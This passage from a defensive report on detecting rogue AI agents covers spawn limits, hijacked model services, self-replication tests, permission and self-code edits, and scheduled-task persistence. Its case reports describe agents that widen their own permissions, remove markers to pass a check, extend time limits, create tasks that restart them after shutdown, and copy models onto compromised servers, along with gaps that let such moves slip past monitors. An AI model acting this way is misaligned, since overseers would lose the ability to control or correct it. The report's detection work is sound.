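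In the last test, the agent runs a script that starts a second agent program with a key from an old settings file. The second agent may call the usual model service, but its program and key are not on the list, so its first model call sets off the alarm. System calls would show the program and the host but not the key, which is encrypted, so checking the key requires the model service's log or a gateway that all model traffic passes through.

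The rule would miss the same agent if it ran on an existing second server. The first machine would show only a remote login, and the model calls would come from the second server. A defender could catch some of these cases by also flagging connections to unlisted hosts, but this would cause more false alarms.

### Limits on number, depth and lifetime

Even approved sub-agents can become a problem if they multiply. A second rule can therefore limit how many sub-agents exist at once, how many levels deep they go and how long each may run. Depth has a large effect. If every agent may start $b$ sub-agents and the lowest level is $d$ levels below the original, the total number of agents is

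$$N = 1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d$$

If each agent starts four sub-agents, one level of spawning gives 5 agents in total, two levels give 21 and three give 85. Extra levels also weaken instructions. In one of OpenAI's October cases, an agent loosened a requirement about the monitor when it passed the job to its sub-agent, and the same could have happened again at each further level.

The limits should count agents, because a limit on processes would either stop the build script or be too high to catch extra agents. The harness can refuse to start a sub-agent beyond the limit and log the attempt. One refused attempt probably means the job was larger than expected, but a person should investigate if the agent keeps trying after a refusal.

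A lifetime limit also catches work that continues after it is needed. If the developer closes the session and a descendant of the agent is still calling a model ten minutes later, something has gone wrong, even if it is only a hung program. The limit does not cover a task set to run later, because nothing needs to be running in the meantime. The harness also cannot count agents that it did not start. A spending limit on the access key restrains those agents only if they use that key.

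### Agents that run on other people's models

An agent running outside the harness needs access to a model, and attackers have begun to build agents that look for one. The security company Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the operators of an attack tool sent the decoy their entire working prompt in the summer of 2026, expecting a live model to carry it out.

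The prompt told the model to scan for targets, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. It came with about 74 tool definitions, including tools for finding more leaked keys and open AI services. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* quotes Symantec, which infers from these tools that the design was "meant to sustain itself", because each break-in could supply resources for the next.

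Symantec's report, published on 21 October 2026, shows that someone built the tool but does not establish what it achieved. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the honeypot did not execute the attacker's tools. It logged over 127,000 outside requests, mostly scans for AI services, attempts to use stolen keys and searches for exposed configuration files. TechRadar reports that Symantec considers the campaign rather widespread but does not give the number of attackers or victims. iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека* reports that the researchers have no evidence that the tool has been used in large-scale attacks.

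Amazon has since described agents in operation. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* reports that the company's decoy servers recorded attackers' agents collecting model-service keys between 3 October and mid-November 2026. Amazon could not verify every outcome in the records it captured.

Such an agent is not rogue from its builder's point of view, but the owner of the hijacked model never authorised it. The owner's lineage rule would not raise an alert, because the model can be called without any process descended from the owner's agents. A bill shows only that somebody used the model. An owner who logs full requests to the model service can also read the agent's instructions and tool descriptions, as Symantec did.

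SC Media's *'LLM hijacking' of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* describes a 2024 experiment in which the security company Permiso deliberately leaked one of its own cloud keys. Strangers began trying to use the key within minutes, but heavy use started only about 40 days later, with more than 75,000 prompts in two days. A company relying on its bill or on an alarm for high volume might have noticed nothing for those 40 days. An alarm on any use of the key could have sounded almost at once, because nobody had a legitimate reason to use it.

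Agents of this kind have many servers to search. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores* (2026) cites a count by SentinelLabs and Censys of 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a program for hosting models on one's own machines. About half of these servers could take actions as well as generate text.

### Can a model copy itself?

A model that installs its own weights elsewhere no longer depends on anyone's model service. In November 2024, METR described a "rogue replication" threat model, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. The UK AI Security Institute then built RepliBench, which tests four parts of the problem: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining the weights, installing them on a machine, and staying there.

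The early RepliBench results are weaker than they sound. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. If attempts are independent, a success rate of about 7% per attempt is enough to reach 50% on that measure.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks results on 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. The tasks included passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on machines and stay there. The institute says the tasks are simplified and considers success in real conditions unlikely. It has also seen no model try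 to replicate spontaneously.

RepliBench scored the steps of self-replication separately. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research combined them in one test, described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They instructed an agent to break into a vulnerable web server, find login credentials and install a working model and harness there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

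| Model | Working copies | Runs without a refusal | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 36 (6%) | 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 36 (81%) | 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 47 (0%) | 50 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 36 (33%) | 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 | 47 (19%) | 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 48 (33%) | 59 (27%) |

The Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not access their own weights and installed a Qwen model instead, so their results measure skill at installing a model rather than at escaping. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others in 2 hours 41 minutes after a single prompt, exploiting a different weakness at each step.

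The targets were easy to attack. Each stored login credentials, had one simple weakness and ran no defensive software, and the researchers gave the agent the target's address. Outside the test, an agent would have to find a vulnerable server with suitable graphics processors, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle. So the test shows that models can complete the chain under favourable conditions, and that newer models do so far more often.

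Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested attempted self-replication without instructions when they had access to a cluster of machines and were under operational pressure. The study created that pressure on purpose, so its result does not contradict the institute's finding. Running extra copies of programs is also a normal use of a cluster, so some of the attempts may have been closer to excessive maintenance than to escape.

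### How visible would a copy be?

The rule about model calls and new machines could miss a copy like the ones in Palisade's test, because the copy runs its own model on an existing machine that the agent has broken into. In most of the Qwen runs, the agent was meant to start a second agent on the original machine to do the copying. The second agent ran the same program and called the same model as the first, so its calls would have matched the permitted list, although the process tree would have shown a second instance of the agent program starting. In the Claude and GPT runs, a single agent did everything, so a defender would have had to notice the connection to an unlisted server or the transfer itself.

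The larger Qwen model's weights are about 119 gigabytes and would take roughly 16 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues that current large models are so big that their covert spread would be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. Air and colleagues are less confident. They list large transfers, unusual use of graphics processors, new model-serving programs and network scanning as possible signals, but point out that the first three are routine wherever people work on AI models. Their agents also used different transfer methods and settings from run to run.

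Both are right, but in different settings. A transfer of 119 gigabytes would be very unusual on the leap-year developer's laptop, and a simple limit on outgoing data would catch it. At a company that moves models between servers all day, the same transfer needs to be checked against a list of planned deployments.

Speed is a more serious problem. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. That median covers intrusions in general, and an automatic alarm triggered by an unlisted host could go off within seconds. But the alarm would help only if it also blocked the connection or someone responded within the hour.

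A model can also reproduce without copying its weight file. Hintze had language models write a program that trains a new model, which then produces the same program. Five of the nine flagship models he asked succeeded, and their offspring also reproduced. The new models were tiny, and Hintze judges that passing on a large model's knowledge this way is impractical for now. It would take billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and days of computing, so a defender would look for sustained use of graphics processors instead of one large transfer.

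Monitoring outgoing transfers is most useful for protecting weights that a company keeps private. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent had the target server download the Qwen weights from Hugging Face, so no large file left the original machine. For models that anyone can download, the target server's owner may be the only person who can see the copy arrive.

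## When does an agent's change to its own code or permissions point to trouble?

Editing a settings file may be enough to give an agent powers that its operator withheld, even if the agent has no copy of its model. The leap-year agent, for example, gave itself access to an extra folder this way. A defender who knows which files to watch can detect such edits fairly easily. Deciding what they mean is harder, because agents also edit their own files for good reasons, and developers build some agents to do so.

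### What an agent can change about itself

Few agents can change their model's weights, because the model usually runs on a provider's servers, but the rest of the agent is mostly ordinary files. The table ranks these parts roughly by how much a change could expand what the agent can do. The last column is a judgement about everyday coding work, not a count.

| Part of the agent | What a change could give it | Does ordinary coding work need it? |
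|---|---|---|
| Harness code | Removal of any check the harness makes, including permission checks | Only if the harness is the project |
| Permission settings | Files, commands or hosts that the operator withheld | Rarely |
| Time and spending limits | More running time, model calls or rented machines | Rarely |
| Tool definitions | New kinds of action within the existing permissions | Sometimes |
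| Training code | Influence over a later model, but nothing in the current run | Only in AI research |
| Skill files | Instructions and scripts for later sessions | Sometimes |
| System instructions | Different standing orders with the same access | Sometimes |
| Stored memory | Different information in later sessions with the same access | Often |

Changes to training code are the hardest to place in the table. They could matter more than any other change listed because they can shape the agent's successor, but they don't affect it until someone runs the training.

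A change to an agent's permissions is more concerning than a change to its instructions because the harness enforces permissions. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, its coding agent, written instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the harness allows. If an agent rewrites its instructions to say that it may use the network, the harness will still block the connection, but if it rewrites its permission settings, the connection may go through.

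Editing memory is much weaker evidence of trouble. Harmless agents save notes all the time, for example that the tests take ten minutes, so an alarm on every memory edit would mostly be set off by routine notes. But an instruction planted in memory can steer later sessions, so a defender should keep old versions of the memory.

The direction of a permission change matters too. If $P$ is the set of actions that the settings allow before an edit and $P'$ is the set they allow afterwards, the edit widens the agent's permissions when

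$$P' \setminus P \neq \varnothing$$

The test is whether the change allows at least one action that wasn't allowed before. An edit that only removes permissions doesn't meet it. For a time or spending limit, the test is whether the change raises or removes the limit.

A one-line edit can greatly widen an agent's permissions. For example, a rule that lets an agent run any Python program lets it do almost anything Python can do. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code ignores such broad rules in "auto" mode, where a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

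An agent can also exceed its task without widening its own powers. *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of whether models seek power, scores the two separately. In one run, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished its assigned log summary, then invented a data-processing job, installed software for it and wrote a script. The judge gave the run the full score of 1 for modifying its environment and 0 for increasing its autonomy. The agent was rogue in this report's sense, but a check of its permission settings would not have detected this.

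### Checking protected files step by step

File-integrity checking uses the same kind of hash as the tamper-evident logs described earlier. It has four steps:

1. The defender lists the protected files and records a hash of each one somewhere the agent cannot write. A saved copy of each file is also useful, because a hash shows that something changed but not what.
2. Whenever a program writes to a protected file, the checker computes a new hash and compares it with the recorded one. A nightly comparison would miss a permission that the agent added at noon and removed at one o'clock.
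3. The checker identifies the process that made the write and traces its parents. This separates an edit by the agent from one that the developer made in a text editor.
4. The checker looks for an approval that came before the write, from someone other than the agent. If it finds one for this exact version, it records the new hash. Otherwise it raises an alarm.

AgentSpy already provides much of the third step, because each alert lists the rule, the system call and the process responsible. Bühler and colleagues suggest that developers could add rules, such as one that bans an agent from modifying its own skill files.

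Attribution is less certain when the harness writes its own settings file. The same process makes the edit whether the user clicked a button or the model requested it, so the defender needs the harness's log to tell which happened.

Some changes never touch a protected file. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, an experimental system that alters its own program while it runs, through monkey patching. Such a change may exist only in the computer's memory, so the file's hash stays the same. An agent may also bypass a check for a single command. In an example from Anthropic, an agent's software release failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped verification. Claude Code's reviewing model blocked the second attempt, but a file check would have missed it because no protected file had changed. It is safer to have a separate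 program enforce important limits under an account that the agent can't use.

### A failing build and two edits

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing build (the process that turns source code into a working program). The agent is allowed to edit the project folder and run the build command, but not to download anything. At 14:02 it corrects a misspelled function name. The build fails again because a software package is missing, and at 14:06 the agent's permission file changes. The hashes below are again invented.

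| Check | Project's source file | Agent's permission file |
|---|---|---|
| Is it protected? | No | Yes |
| Did the hash change? | No need to check | Yes, from a41c to 93de |
| What wrote it? | The agent's editing tool | A script that the agent started |
| Was there prior approval? | Yes, the task covers it | No |
| Result | No alarm | Alarm |

Compared with its saved copy, the permission file has one new line, which allows downloads from any host. The edit was unapproved, and it also expands what the agent is permitted to do.

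By 14:08 the agent has downloaded the package and the build passes. But the new line covers every host, so for two minutes the agent could have downloaded something else. The developer should still pause the agent, restore the old file and check the record of network connections for those minutes. If the agent contacted only the package's usual source, it was most likely over-eager, and the developer can allow that one host and let the agent continue.

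If the agent had asked at 14:05 and the developer had agreed, the same edit would have raised no alarm. Claude Code builds this request into its handling of "protected paths", which include the agent's own configuration and the startup files of the command shell. Anthropic lists what happens when the agent tries to write to one:

| Mode | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Manual, or automatic acceptance of file edits | The harness asks the user |
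| Auto | A second model decides |
| Pre-approved tools only | The harness refuses |
| Permission checks bypassed | The write goes ahead |

The first row has a weakness for defenders who rely on approvals, because one option in the approval prompt lets the agent edit its own settings for the rest of the session without asking again. A developer who chooses that option to allow one host also approves any later edit to those settings in that session. Tying each approval to the hash of one version of the settings would avoid this.

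In auto mode, the approval may not come from a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* presents the mode as a balance between safety and users' wish not to be interrupted. That aim is reasonable because people who see constant approval requests may stop reading them. But for later investigations, the approval record should state whether a person or a model made the decision.

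The harness can also limit what an unapproved edit achieves. In Claude Code, for example, editing a project's settings file cannot turn on auto mode or the mode that bypasses checks. An attempt to do so would still be worth investigating, because fixing a build doesn't require it.

### Agents built to change themselves

For some agents, editing their own code is the authorised task. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself once it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

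Their system starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive, usually one that scores well and has few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own past attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the modified agent on programming problems and archives it if it can still edit code. The underlying model stays the same.

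After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a standard test of software repair, compared with 20% for the original. It had gained a more precise editing tool, and it now made several attempts at a problem and chose the best. Because an agent was asked to edit itself in every round, a rule that flagged all self-modification would have raised at least 80 false alarms.

*Organon* (2026) describes another case, an agent for scientific discovery that made a median of 11 revisions to itself per run. In seven of the runs, it improved on the starting program only after modifying itself. On one geometry problem, it made no progress for 35 attempts until it changed how it allotted computing time to further work. Allotting that time was part of its job, even though changing how it did so looks like changing a limit. An agent with an ordinary task may also work this way.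 Live-SWE-Agent, for example, rewrites its own tools while it repairs software.

### What replaces a ban on self-modification

For these agents, a defender can replace the ban with approval, version history and tests that the agent cannot edit.

Approval works best when it covers a defined part of the agent instead of every edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which ran in a sandbox with a strict time limit, could change an agent's tools and workflow but not the program that chose agents and maintained the archive. An alarm could therefore fire on any write outside the permitted code. This boundary is harder to draw when a system can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can do this. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

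A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and produced around six new agents a day, so people could also review more of these edits than one might expect. An agent that rewrites its tools in the middle of a repair would leave much less time for review.

Version history lets a reviewer find the edit that introduced a problem and restore the version before it. As with any other log, the agent must not be able to alter this history, because it could then hide what it changed.

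An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows why the tests need protection as well. The model sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as plain text, without using the tool. The researchers asked the system to fix this problem. To measure progress, they had the agent's code add markers to genuine tool records, then searched the model's own text for imitations of those markers. They told the agents not to change the markers and hid the checking program from them.

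One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by honest means. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage, but it had removed the markers the check relied on, and the model's fault remained. The researchers had told the agents to edit themselves but had explicitly forbidden this edit. Such results were more common when the agents could see the checking program.

Hiding the test helped but was not enough, because the test relied on markers that the agent's own code produced. A record of tool calls kept outside that code would have been harder to undermine. The version history showed exactly which lines had been removed.

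Developers, as well as defenders, have reason to keep agents from corrupting these tests. University of Cambridge's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) observes that self-improving agents eventually stop improving, and that the point at which they stop depends partly on how well the developer measures improvement.

### Agents that extended their own time limits

An early and much-discussed case from 2024 involved Sakana AI's AI Scientist, a system that generated research ideas, wrote and ran the experiments, and drafted papers about them. The paper *The AI Scientist* reports two unexpected actions by the system. In one run, it edited its code so that the script launched itself, and the script then kept relaunching endlessly. In another, an experiment exceeded its time limit, and the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

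Nobody had asked for either change, but the system had instructions to edit code. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent assessment, explains that the system carried out its ideas by revising an experiment script up to five times. Sakana AI describes the edits as changes to the system's "own code" and mentions no rule against changing the limit. If the limit was in the script the system had to revise, the system may have treated it like any other line that was causing a failure. The case is good evidence that an agent may remove a limit to finish a task, but it does little to show that this system was seeking resources for their own sake.

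Sakana AI recommends running the system in a sandbox. That helps only if something outside the sandbox enforces the time limit. In AgentSpy, for example, a program outside the virtual machine shuts the machine down when the total time limit is reached, whatever the agent is doing.

A more recent case shows that such a change can be an innocent mistake. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) tested research agents in five runs, each of which took 6.5 to 11.7 hours of active work to reach a first draft. The harness sometimes condensed an agent's conversation to save space. In three runs, the agent then mistook an old instruction to resume for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. One of the three agents noticed the error and withdrew the extension.

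Nobody had asked for these extra extensions, so an alarm would have been correct each time. But 260 seconds is about 1% of even the shortest run, and the researchers could take the true times from separate records. A defender might log an extension of that size and pause the agent only if it repeats the change or asks for much more time.

### How often agents loosen their own restrictions

Isolated cases don't show how common this behaviour is, but some figures are available in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's monitoring found that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions and escalated a sub-agent's permissions in fewer than 0.01%. The labels for these two behaviours imply that nobody had authorised them,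 although a model can circumvent a restriction without changing any settings.

A completion is a single response from the model, and one agent run can contain hundreds. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and each completion carried the same independent risk, about 5% of runs with 500 completions would include at least one case. The true share could be far lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit and cases probably cluster in a few runs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* adds that nearly all the severe incidents Anthropic reported came from earlier internal versions of the model.

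*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real transcripts, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and others from the researchers' own coding agents. In 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, the researchers found severe cases of an agent weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. This category is broader than changes to an agent's own settings, so 1.9% is not the rate of permission edits. The finding suggests that the problem arises in everyday coding, not only in tests designed to provoke it.

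The agents in such cases have usually left evidence behind. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards. None involved effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. METR relied mostly on public reports and says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept private. OpenAI's October cases already look like an exception, since one agent had the monitor's alerts turned off.

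## When does a scheduled task point to trouble?

An agent that has widened its own permissions can use them only while it is running. A scheduled task removes that limit by making the computer, a cloud service or the harness run something later, when the developer may have closed the session and stopped watching. If the leap-year agent schedules a script for 2 a.m., the script's parent process will be the scheduler, so process lineage won't lead back to the agent.

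### Persistence and the kinds of scheduled task

Security analysts call this persistence. In MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, the term covers techniques for keeping access to a system "across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions that could cut off their access". The catalogue's entry *Scheduled Task/Job* (T1053, created 2017; version 2.4, last revised October 2025) covers adversaries who abuse a scheduler to run malicious code, once or repeatedly. The entry applies only to adversaries, but a task an agent leaves behind by mistake also keeps running.

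| Kind of task | When it runs | Where a defender can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Cron job (Linux, macOS) | At set times | The crontab file, which lists the jobs, and the cron log |
| System timer (Linux) | At set times or at startup | A timer file and a service file with the same name |
| Windows scheduled task | At set times, at startup or at login | Task Scheduler, and event 4698 in the security log if auditing is on |
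| Startup-folder entry (Windows) | When the user logs in | The folder itself |
| Cloud task | At set times, or when an outside event triggers it | The task list in the user's account |
| Harness reminder or loop | At set times, usually while the harness is running | The harness's own task list |

ATT&CK files startup-folder entries under T1547.001, so a defender who searches alerts only for T1053, the code for scheduled tasks, will miss them. MITRE ATT&CK's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2020), the entry on Linux timers, distinguishes privileged timers from those in a user's own home folder. A coding agent with the developer's ordinary access could create a timer in the developer's home folder.

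### Scheduling as a product feature

A scheduled task is weaker evidence of trouble than it used to be, because agent products now offer scheduling as a feature. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant released in November 2025, is designed to act without waiting for a prompt (Krebs on Security, 2026). According to OpenClaw's *Automations*, its built-in scheduler stores jobs, wakes the agent at the right time and can send the output to a chat channel or web address, or not send it at all. The internet company Cloudflare offers a similar scheduler for agents on its platform, and according to its *Schedule tasks*, scheduled tasks survive a restart of the agent.

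Claude Code has three kinds of scheduled work, which Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* compares:

| | Loop in a session | Desktop task | Cloud task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the computer be on? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Must a session be open? | Yes | No, but the app must be | No |
| Can it use local files? | Yes | Yes | No, it works on a fresh copy of the project |
| Shortest interval | 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 hour |

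Recurring loops expire after seven days, which Anthropic says "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run". A loop that repeats every five minutes can still run about 2,000 times in that period. A company can also disable the scheduler inside sessions with one setting, and the owner of a Team or Enterprise account can stop all cloud tasks.

Older detection rules can miss jobs created in these built-in schedulers. On Linux, ATT&CK suggests looking for changes to cron files and timers, followed by runs under unusual users or at unusual intervals. But *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*, an earlier page of OpenClaw's documentation, describes a scheduler that runs inside OpenClaw's own gateway program, so a new job changes none of those files. A defender would have to read the harness's task list instead, which OpenClaw makes fairly easy with commands for listing jobs and showing their past runs.

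### Six questions about a task

When the user's own tools create scheduled tasks every day, finding one says little. A defender has to look at the particular task.

- **Did the user ask for recurring work?** The request has to come from someone with the authority to make it.
- **Does the task end?** A one-time reminder in Claude Code deletes itself after it runs, whereas a cron job normally continues until someone removes it.
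- **Whose credentials does it use?** Anthropic warns that whatever a cloud task does through a user's linked accounts appears as that user's work. A colleague who receives a message may not realise that a schedule sent it.
- **What does it start?** A fixed program is easier to check than another agent, which may create further tasks. Nous Research prevents this in its agent, Hermes, by disabling the scheduling tools during scheduled runs.
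- **Did the agent report it to the user?** The report should include how often the task runs and when it stops.
- **Does it survive the agent's removal?** A loop tied to a session stops when the session ends, but a cron job or cloud task can outlast the agent that created it.

Suppose one user asks an agent for a nightly backup. A second user asks an agent to keep checking whether a new version of a website has gone live. The site goes live at noon, but the checks continue because nobody cancels them. A third user asks an agent only to fix a bug, and the agent creates a task that starts the agent again every morning.

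| Question | Nightly backup | Forgotten polling loop | Task that restarts the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested? | Yes | Yes, but only until noon | No |
| Does it end? | No, by design | No, because nobody set an end | No |
| Credentials | An account that can read the files and write to the backup | The user's | The user's |
| What does it start? | A copying program | A model call every five minutes | The agent |
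| Reported? | Yes | Yes, but without an end time | No |
| Survives removal? | Yes, as it should | Only if it runs outside the harness | Yes, and it reverses a shutdown |

The backup and the restart task both run indefinitely and outlast the session, so those two rows do not distinguish them. They differ in what was requested, what the agent reported and what the task starts. The backup is no cause for alarm. The polling loop wastes money and should be removed, but it gives little reason to suspect the agent of anything else. The restart task justifies pausing the agent and removing the task before anyone investigates, because otherwise the agent may be running again by morning.

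Even a restart task can be legitimate. An always-on assistant has to start again after a power cut, so its installer may create one with the owner's agreement. The record of which process created the task, and when, should show whether it was the installer or the agent. The owner must also have agreed to the installation, which a normal installation record would not prove. Krebs on Security describes an attack on the coding assistant Cline that installed OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of machines without their owners' consent.

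### Background loops in *Agents of Chaos*

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes real cases that resemble the forgotten loop. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to provoke failures in OpenClaw agents, each running on its own virtual machine. One researcher, who did not own the agents, tried four times to draw them into endless work.

In the first attempt, an agent named Ash had to watch its files until nothing was changing. It checked for about three minutes and then stopped, as it should have. The researcher then asked Ash to write the time of each check into a file and to watch that same file for signs that it was out of date. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported "Setup Complete". When asked what would happen with ten files, it correctly listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop.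 It still left the scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

The third attempt, a conversation between Ash and an agent named Flux, ended on its own after about six minutes. In the fourth, the researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages. The agents did so for about an hour before stopping the cron jobs that kept the exchange going. Flux had also created a cron job with no end date to check for new messages from Ash.

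Ash's two scripts would not appear in any list of scheduled jobs, because they were ordinary processes that never finished. ATT&CK's advice for containers covers scripts like these, which wait and repeat, as well as cron jobs. Another problem is that the request for monitoring came from someone other than the owner, whose server had to carry the load. A check that looked only for a request in the conversation would have passed both the scripts and the cron job.

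The researcher in the case study was trying to make agents leave such work behind, so the study shows that they can do so but not how often they do. Elsewhere in the study, the agents rarely created cron jobs unless their owner told them to. An unrequested job may therefore still be good evidence of trouble, even on a platform built for scheduling. I would not rely heavily on this, because cron jobs on these machines often failed until an upgrade on 10 February, and other models may behave differently.

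OpenClaw also woke each agent every 30 minutes to follow a checklist in a text file, which the agent could edit. An agent could give itself future work by adding a line to that file, without creating a scheduled task. If a harness works this way, defenders should watch the checklist for changes.

### A blocked startup script

A case that the security company Sophos found on a customer's machine is harder to judge. Cursor, an AI coding tool, ran a script in PowerShell, a Windows command language. The script tried to write a second script into the Windows startup folder, where it would have run each time the user logged in. Sophos' software blocked the write. *When AI agents look like attackers*, in which Sophos describes the case, covers a week of alerts from June 2026, most of them unrelated to persistence.

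The second script's file name began with "Launch-EZConvert", which suggests it was meant to open an application called EZConvert. Sophos did not have the script's contents and could not confirm its purpose. A developer building a file converter might well have wanted it to open at login. It is also possible that nobody asked for the script. The file name is poor evidence because whoever writes a file chooses its name.

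Sophos, which sells the software that blocked the write, considers any write to the startup folder a red flag unless it comes from a trusted installer. Blocking seems reasonable here, since a developer who wanted the script could add it by hand in a minute. But to determine whether the agent was rogue, someone would need to see the script and the user's request, and the request would be in Cursor's trajectory, not in the alert.

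### Alerts on persistence created by AI tools

For cases like this one, Elastic recommends raising an alert when a process descended from an AI tool creates any form of persistence. Elastic sells such detection, but alerting at that moment makes sense, because the process tree still connects the agent to the task when the agent creates it and no longer does when the task runs at 2 a.m.

The rule would also fire on a nightly backup if an agent set it up, so someone has to compare each alert with what the user requested. The rule also works only if the operating system registers the task's creation. It could miss a job inside OpenClaw's scheduler or a Claude Code cloud task, so the harness's list and the cloud account's list must be checked separately.

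### When the harm comes later

Creating a task may look harmless because any harm comes later, when the task runs. MITRE ATT&CK's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2019), the entry for Windows, gives examples from ordinary malware. NotPetya created a task that restarted the computer an hour after infection, and Meteor scheduled its data-destroying component to run once, at 23:55. Until then, the visible evidence was a task with a name and a start time. The names are often misleading too, since several groups in the entry disguised their tasks as software updates.

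Reading the script when the agent schedules it helps, but the script can change before it runs. Suppose a user lets an agent set up the nightly backup and edit files in the project folder, where the backup script is stored:

| Time | Action | Would a check on that action object? |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent schedules the script for 02:00 | No, the user asked for a backup |
| 15:10 | The agent edits the script so that it also deletes the originals | No, the agent may edit files in this folder |
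| 02:00 | The scheduler runs the script | No, it runs the approved task on time |

A defender can close this gap by recording the script's hash at approval and checking it before every run, or by moving the approved script to a folder the agent can't write to. With either measure, someone must approve each legitimate fix to the script. The schedule needs the same protection. In the SolarWinds intrusion, attackers altered an existing legitimate task to run their tools and then restored its original settings, so a rule that detects only new tasks would have missed the change.

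Hashes are less useful for a task that wakes an agent, because the stored prompt does not determine what the agent will do. "Review the latest changes" can lead to different actions each night, depending on what the agent reads. The instructions may also be in a separate file. For example, Claude Code's loops can read their default prompt from a file, and an edit to that file takes effect on the next run without changing the schedule.

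Anthropic limits the authority of its cloud tasks by not treating a stored prompt as approval for actions during a run. It also warns that a run marked "Succeeded" may not have done what the prompt asked, so the user has to check the transcript. A defender should keep a separate trajectory for every run, check it against the written list of permissions, and record which session created the task, so that they can trace a later harmful action to the agent that scheduled the task.

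## How many alarms on single actions would be false?

All four indicators have innocent causes, so a defender who sets alarms on them will sometimes stop an agent that has done nothing wrong. If a run is one task from start to finish, precision is the share of alarms that concern rogue runs. Even a rule that rarely misjudges a run can have very low precision, because harmless runs vastly outnumber rogue ones.

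### From error rates to precision

The true-positive rate, $t$, is the share of rogue runs that raise an alarm. The false-positive rate, $f$, is the share of harmless runs that do. To get from these to precision, a defender also needs the share of all runs that are rogue, $p$. Out of $N$ runs, $pN$ are rogue and raise $tpN$ alarms, while $(1-p)N$ are harmless and raise $f(1-p)N$ alarms. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives

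$$\text{precision} = \frac{tp}{tp + f(1-p)}$$

Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 runs a day and 1 in 10,000 is rogue. A rule detects 90% of the rogue runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. (These numbers are illustrative.)

| | Runs | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless | 99,990 | about 1,000 | about 98,990 |

Only 9 of roughly 1,009 alarms are right, a precision of about 0.9%. Catching all ten rogue runs would raise precision to just 1.0%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 8%. For half the alarms to be right, the rule could produce no more than nine false alarms a day, a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or one in about 11,000 harmless runs.

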